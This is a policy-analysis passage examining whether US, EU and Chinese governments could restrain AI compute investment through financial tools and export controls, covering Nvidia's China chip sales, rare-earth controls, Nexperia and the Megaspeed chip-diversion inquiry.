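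In Europe, oversight of outbound investment mostly consists of gathering facts. In January 2025 the Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology since 2021, and report fully by the end of June 2026. The recommendation gave no power to stop a deal.

China comes closest to controlling investment as a whole. Companies need government registration or approval to invest abroad, and individuals may normally change only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year. Foreign investors face a national-security review and ownership limits in some data and telecoms businesses. The government also owns the largest banks, so it can tell them to lend more to chipmakers and less to other borrowers.

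Beijing could probably combine these powers with its approvals for new data centres to slow total spending. But Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for a great deal from their profits, and state ownership of the banks evidently did not stop local governments from building data centres that stood largely idle. A government so short of good chips is also unlikely to want to cap spending on them.

| Power | Whom it can block | Whether it can cap total AI investment |
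|---|---|---|
| US inward screening | Foreign buyers and some minority investors | No |
| US outbound rule and COINS Act | American investors in certain Chinese companies | No |
| US sanctions | Named foreign companies and banks that serve them | No, though they could cripple one company |
| US equity stakes | Nobody directly | No; the money adds to investment |
| EU inward screening | Foreign buyers, country by country | No |
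| EU outbound monitoring | Nobody | No |
| Chinese capital controls | Chinese money going abroad | Only the part that goes abroad |
| Chinese state banks and funds | Borrowers who depend on them | Partly; companies can still use their profits |
| Chinese limits on foreign investors | Foreign investors | No |

### Raising the price of money

A government that wants less AI investment in general could make borrowing more expensive or forbid some of it. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting leverage in AI and private credit, partly by making banks hold more capital against such loans and capping how much they lend to these sectors. This is the closest the regulators' proposals come to a cap. It is meant to protect banks, and borrowers could still go to the bond market or private funds.

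Higher interest rates affect all lenders at once, but the strongest companies have so far kept borrowing. Vossos found that average yields on American corporate bonds rose by about 1.2 percentage points in 2026, to 5.97%, while companies sold 30% more bonds than a year earlier, even though sales had tended to fall when yields rose over the previous ten years. Meta has had to offer more than 7%, and riskier data-centre companies more than 9%, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*.

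When credit tightens, weaker companies suffer first. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave paid $640 million in interest, about a quarter of its $2.6 billion revenue, and spent $9.4 billion on construction and equipment. In October Elon Musk said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies that earn money only from AI data centres, and predicted that more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk competes with these companies to sell computing power, but Morgan Stanley also sees a widening gap between the four largest hyperscalers and everyone else. A general credit squeeze would therefore leave fewer companies owning AI computing power, mostly those that already own the majority of it.

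The US government once had a more direct tool, the Credit Control Act of 1969, which let the president authorise the Federal Reserve to control any or all lending to fight inflation. President Carter used it in March 1980, mainly to restrain consumer credit, and the Federal Reserve lifted the controls within months, after a sharp recession had begun. The act expired in 1982. Congress could pass a similar law for data centres, but it would still cover only borrowed money.

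### Whether a few institutions make control easy

Some people expect finance to be the easiest layer to control because enormous sums pass through a few institutions, and the evidence partly supports them. One bank arranged the sale of Hyperion's bonds, six firms are helping Nvidia seek $500 billion, and five managers hold more than half the assets of private credit funds run from Britain. Banks and fund managers could also lose their licences, so they would obey a clear order much more readily than a smuggler would.

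None of these institutions is as hard to replace as TSMC. A company that can't get a bank loan can sell bonds or issue shares. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion from shares in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. Others can lease the equipment, accept money from a supplier or approach a state fund in the Gulf. Each source has its own regulator, often in another country. To stop the build-out by limiting money, a government would have to close all of these sources, whereas one missing type of memory can delay a chip however much money the buyer has.

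The largest companies can also manage without lenders for a while. If the United States had banned all outside finance for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in January 2026, their operating cash flow would still have covered everything they spent in the next nine months. The ban would matter more in 2027, when a Barclays banker expects hyperscalers to spend about $1 trillion. At the rate of the first nine months, the four would generate about $664 billion of operating cash in 2026, and about $820 billion in 2027 if that grew by 24% again. The ban would then cut planned spending by a little under a fifth, and the four could still spend more than they did in 2026.

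That estimate is rough. It assumes the hyperscalers spend all their cash on construction, and the $1 trillion may include Oracle. It also ignores that OpenAI and Anthropic pay the hyperscalers partly with investors' money, so if the ban covered AI developers too, the cash flow that makes the hyperscalers independent would shrink. Financial controls would thus be most effective against the developers and neoclouds that can't yet fund themselves. To limit the four very profitable hyperscalers, Congress would have to regulate what they may build, which it could do without involving the banks.

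## Whether governments use the powers they have

Congress could limit how much American companies build, but it has not tried. Governments have been more willing to use their powers against foreigners, though they often suspend a measure or make exceptions once it becomes expensive. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and China each blocked Nvidia sales that the other was willing to allow. China also imposed controls on minerals and then suspended them. American officials reportedly argued for about a year over whether to blacklist one company in Singapore.

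### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China under American rules. In April 2025 news reports claimed that the Trump administration had dropped plans to restrict it after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had dinner with the president. But within a week it emerged that officials had told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China "for the indefinite future", according to The Diplomat's *The US Flip-flop Over H20 Chip Restrictions*. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion, plus $15 billion in lost revenue, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang celebrates lift on some GPU export bans*.

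The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, and in August it announced an unusual deal in which Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025).

China then restricted chip purchases by its own companies. Its internet regulator informally told ByteDance and Alibaba that summer to pause new H20 orders, according to the Czech news report *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení* (Patria.cz). By November Beijing had banned its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to almost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025).

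On 4 December 2025 six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that the bill would have made officials refuse, for at least 30 months, licences for chips stronger than those already allowed. Four days later President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a much stronger chip with the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and more memory.

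BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Two of its conditions protected American buyers. Sales to China could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Shipments to China and Macau also could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). This ceiling rises with American demand, so it sets no fixed limit on China's supply. Each chip also had to pass through the United States, where the government could charge a 25% tariff.

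Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but few chips arrived. Congress heard in July 2026 that exports had been minimal. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should prefer Chinese processors for running models. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing unnamed sources, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

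Those 600,000 chips have nearly a third as much computing power as all the AI chips that Epoch AI estimates were in mainland China and Hong Kong at the end of 2025. They also equal about two-thirds of Huawei's expected production for 2026. Chinese companies wanted them, as prices showed: by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing was thus willing to put its own AI companies at a disadvantage, apparently to avoid relying more on American technology.

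On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed chips of that generation to China. These products had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

The H200 trade therefore needed the consent of both governments and Nvidia, and each withheld it at different times. But the H200 was only part of Nvidia's business with China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price. These figures count orders rather than deliveries, but they suggest that stopping sales of one chip does not end Chinese demand for American hardware.

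### Rare earths and Nexperia

China can also withhold materials that foreign chipmakers need. The Affiliates Rule, which extended BIS's blacklists to subsidiaries, took effect on 29 September 2025, according to Swanson's *BIS Institutes 50 Percent Ownership Rule For Listed Entities* (2025). Ten days later Beijing greatly expanded its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking.

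Like American controls, China's new ones claimed authority over foreign goods, covering products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. They also required individual review of exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer, advanced memory, or the machines that produce either. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

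Neither side carried out its full threat. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended the new controls before most had taken effect. The United States agreed to delay the Affiliates Rule, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling certain minerals to the United States, which it had introduced the same month BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory.

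| Chinese control | Main materials | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 licensing | Seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 expansion | More rare earths, industrial diamonds, battery materials and technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on sales to the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Suspended until 27 January 2027; exporters still need licences |
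| December 2024 ban on sales to American military users | Goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, stresses that Beijing has suspended particular restrictions without dismantling its export control system (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

Chipmakers need rare earths for their machines and for polishing wafers, so a long interruption in supply could reduce production of accelerators. Gallium and germanium are less central because AI processors are mostly silicon, but data centres need power electronics made with gallium and optical fibre made with germanium. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S.*, China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, so supplies lost to a ban would be hard to replace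 quickly. A ban would probably affect power supplies and network equipment before it affected Nvidia's processors.

Beijing won a concession after using its new controls only briefly. The threat of those controls may also have weakened other American measures. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Washington had held off blacklisting the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The Commerce Department made no additions to its Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Sparing CXMT matters especially because Huawei's future production depends heavily on CXMT's memory.

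The Dutch government had a harder time when it used an emergency power that same autumn. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of them for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered Nexperia. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions, because he feared Nexperia would move technology and production out of Europe.

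Four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Many of Nexperia's European-made chips were packaged in China, so carmakers soon faced shortages. China began to allow exports again in November, and the minister suspended his order on the 19th.

Nexperia makes simple chips of a kind found in servers, not AI accelerators, but its case is relevant to whether the Netherlands would use ASML against a much larger country. Dutch law gave the minister power over the company's headquarters, while China had power over a stage of production that the company couldn't quickly move. ASML would be harder for China to replace than Nexperia, but the Dutch government would still have to consider what Beijing could withhold in return.

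### The Megaspeed inquiry

In November 2026 a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, showed how long the American government could wait before using an ordinary export-control power. Nvidia had found about 50,000 fewer of its chips at Megaspeed's sites than the company had imported. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no court has ruled on it.

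The table combines the official timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) with later events. Entries marked "reported" come from unnamed officials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | American authorities open an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list |
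| Autumn 2025 | Officials from other departments begin pressing Commerce to act (reported) |
| May, August and 5 November 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diversion (reported) |
| 12 November 2026 | Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS issues its rule on rented chips |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed; Nvidia reinstates Huang |

Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 13 November that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

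Fear of Beijing's response reportedly caused the delay. Axios reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war, and that he and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had resisted pressure to act. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* summarises the account, which relies on six unnamed senior sources. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. Commerce might also have moved slowly to avoid disrupting the Justice Department's criminal case, though several departments evidently thought they could act sooner.

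Lutnick's department and those that wanted to act also disagreed over the rented-chip rule, for which the Treasury and the National Security Council supplied the text. American power over exports therefore depends partly on which officials have the president's attention. If the reports are accurate, even the president's approval was not enough to get Megaspeed listed in May or August.

Experts disagree about what the eventual listing achieved. Chris McGuire thinks it has almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI processors. Commerce left out a provision it normally uses to extend Entity List restrictions to more goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of these processors in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced processors, and that the listing means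 BIS will normally refuse Megaspeed a licence. The reply seems right for Nvidia's best chips, but McGuire's objection is stronger for less powerful ones that the worldwide rule may not cover.

Cooperation with Singapore also appears to have been limited. In November its government said it had received little help from the United States in its investigation into chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. Washington has often complained that it can't see what happens to chips abroad, so it is surprising that it may not have made full use of Singapore's investigation.

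Huang resigned after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, saying senior officials had indicated that his return posed no security risk. Huang testified to a House committee that Vice President JD Vance had called the board to urge his return (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

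The government thus helped restore Nvidia's chief executive while it was still investigating the company's exports. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas over possible smuggling, although an unnamed source told NPR that Nvidia is not a target. The day before the reinstatement, Bessent said the administration had still not received the explanations it wanted about Nvidia's compliance, according to Voice of America's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*.

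On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. A year earlier he had said Nvidia had found "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that under questioning he maintained his earlier statements were truthful, because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them, and said no company could stop smuggling alone.

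In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about smuggling and suggested that Nvidia's political donations might explain why the administration had failed to act (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he did not believe Trump had expected anything in return for supporting his reinstatement (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*). The committee has not established Warren's claims. Lutnick is due to testify behind closed doors on 17 December.

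Technical evidence of Chinese access to restricted chips is also growing. A recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Even if the finding is right, the patterns can't show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them in Malaysia.

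### Why governments hold back

The most obvious reason for governments not to use their powers is that they want the growth AI companies promise. Trump welcomed Huang's return, saying that Huang's leadership was essential to Nvidia's success and to American prosperity. Nvidia's shares jumped 33% when trading opened after the announcement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge*. In *Jensen Returns*, Schneider argues that the earlier fall in the share price drove the change of course, and calls this "policy by stock ticker". Officials may have had other reasons, but a company this important to the stock market is difficult to punish.

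Export controls may currently cost Nvidia less than its supporters claim. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rented-chip rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because demand already exceeded supply. If other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell them the chips it can't sell to a company serving China. Controls would cost Nvidia much more if the AI boom ended and those customers disappeared.

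Government revenue is probably a minor reason. A 25% tariff on all $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have brought in $600 million for the quarter. That is more than twice BIS's entire 2026 budget, but negligible for the US government. Support for an industry that employs people, pays other taxes and attracts investment matters much more.

Military competition makes governments want to restrict their rivals without restricting themselves. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor of the SAFE Chips Act, wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that American companies could build the next generation of models at home. Huang disagreed about sales to China but told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". Both want the United States to stay ahead, and neither position requires an American data centre to use fewer chips.

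China's restrictions on Nvidia are different because they hinder Chinese companies in the short term. Beijing has evidently decided that a stronger domestic chip industry is worth some delay in building AI systems. This is good evidence that a government can put its own technology companies at a disadvantage, but it does little to show that China would limit AI itself, since the policy is meant to give those companies a more secure chip supply later.

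The United States does enforce its laws against some American companies. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS's total financial penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. He also cited a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials and a $95 million penalty on Cadence over software exports. But at the rate of profit in its third fiscal quarter, Nvidia earns $324 million in about half a day. Penalties of this size might deter a supplier or reseller, but they would not by themselves seriously threaten Nvidia.

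### Whether restraint could end quickly

A more sympathetic reading is that governments have weighed the consequences and are saving their strongest measures for when they need them. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its push for independence while Blackwell kept the United States ahead. Kessler similarly defended the January rule, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. McGuire thinks this was a mistake, but officials may still have considered the consequences.

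China's suspended mineral controls fit this reading even better. China kept the legal rules and the officials who issue licences, and has extended the suspensions for only two months at a time. It could let the suspensions expire in January without writing a new policy. The United States is in a similar position with the Affiliates Rule, which it has already drafted and used.

Governments can also act quickly when political conditions change. In 2025 the H20 ban took effect as soon as officials informed Nvidia. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS issued it, and Holland & Knight expects it to immediately disrupt some chip designers in countries such as Israel. In the same two weeks Nvidia stopped its licensed H200 shipments and Commerce listed Megaspeed. Nvidia had long lobbied for looser controls, but by the end of the month it was supporting legislation to strengthen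 the legal basis for the rented-chip rule, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

But this speed came after a long delay. National Law Review points out that BIS took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, a delay that apparently left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad. If the delay was deliberate, officials chose to leave open a gap that they later described as a threat to national security. The disagreement became public because of a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, not because of new evidence about the size of the gap.

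Quick action also has less effect once the chips have shipped. BIS could start refusing H200 licences immediately, but it could not recall the chips in Hong Kong. China's mineral controls partly share this weakness, because foreign companies can stockpile during a suspension. A government that waits for a crisis may therefore be able to restrict new supply but not the hardware that caused the crisis.

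An emergency does not necessarily reduce the drawbacks of acting. If the danger came from Chinese AI, American officials might accept a trade war they had previously avoided. But China would still have the same incentive to use its minerals as leverage, and companies in both countries would argue that this was the worst time to fall behind. If an accident inside an American data centre caused the crisis, restricting exports would do little to help.

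Congress could try to make export controls less dependent on the president. McGuire and Peter Harrell, another former official, argue in Schneider's discussion for laws that would compel Commerce to refuse certain licences. The SAFE Chips Act would have done this for a limited time. Such laws would make the controls harder to trade away in negotiations, but also harder to relax if they turned out to be wrong. The president could still enforce the controls weakly.

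A limit on American data centres would take longer, because no agency, including BIS, has a cap ready to impose. Warren told the Senate committee that Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this next year. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, wanted to close the door to China completely, but he also told the committee that sitting out the AI race was "not an option".
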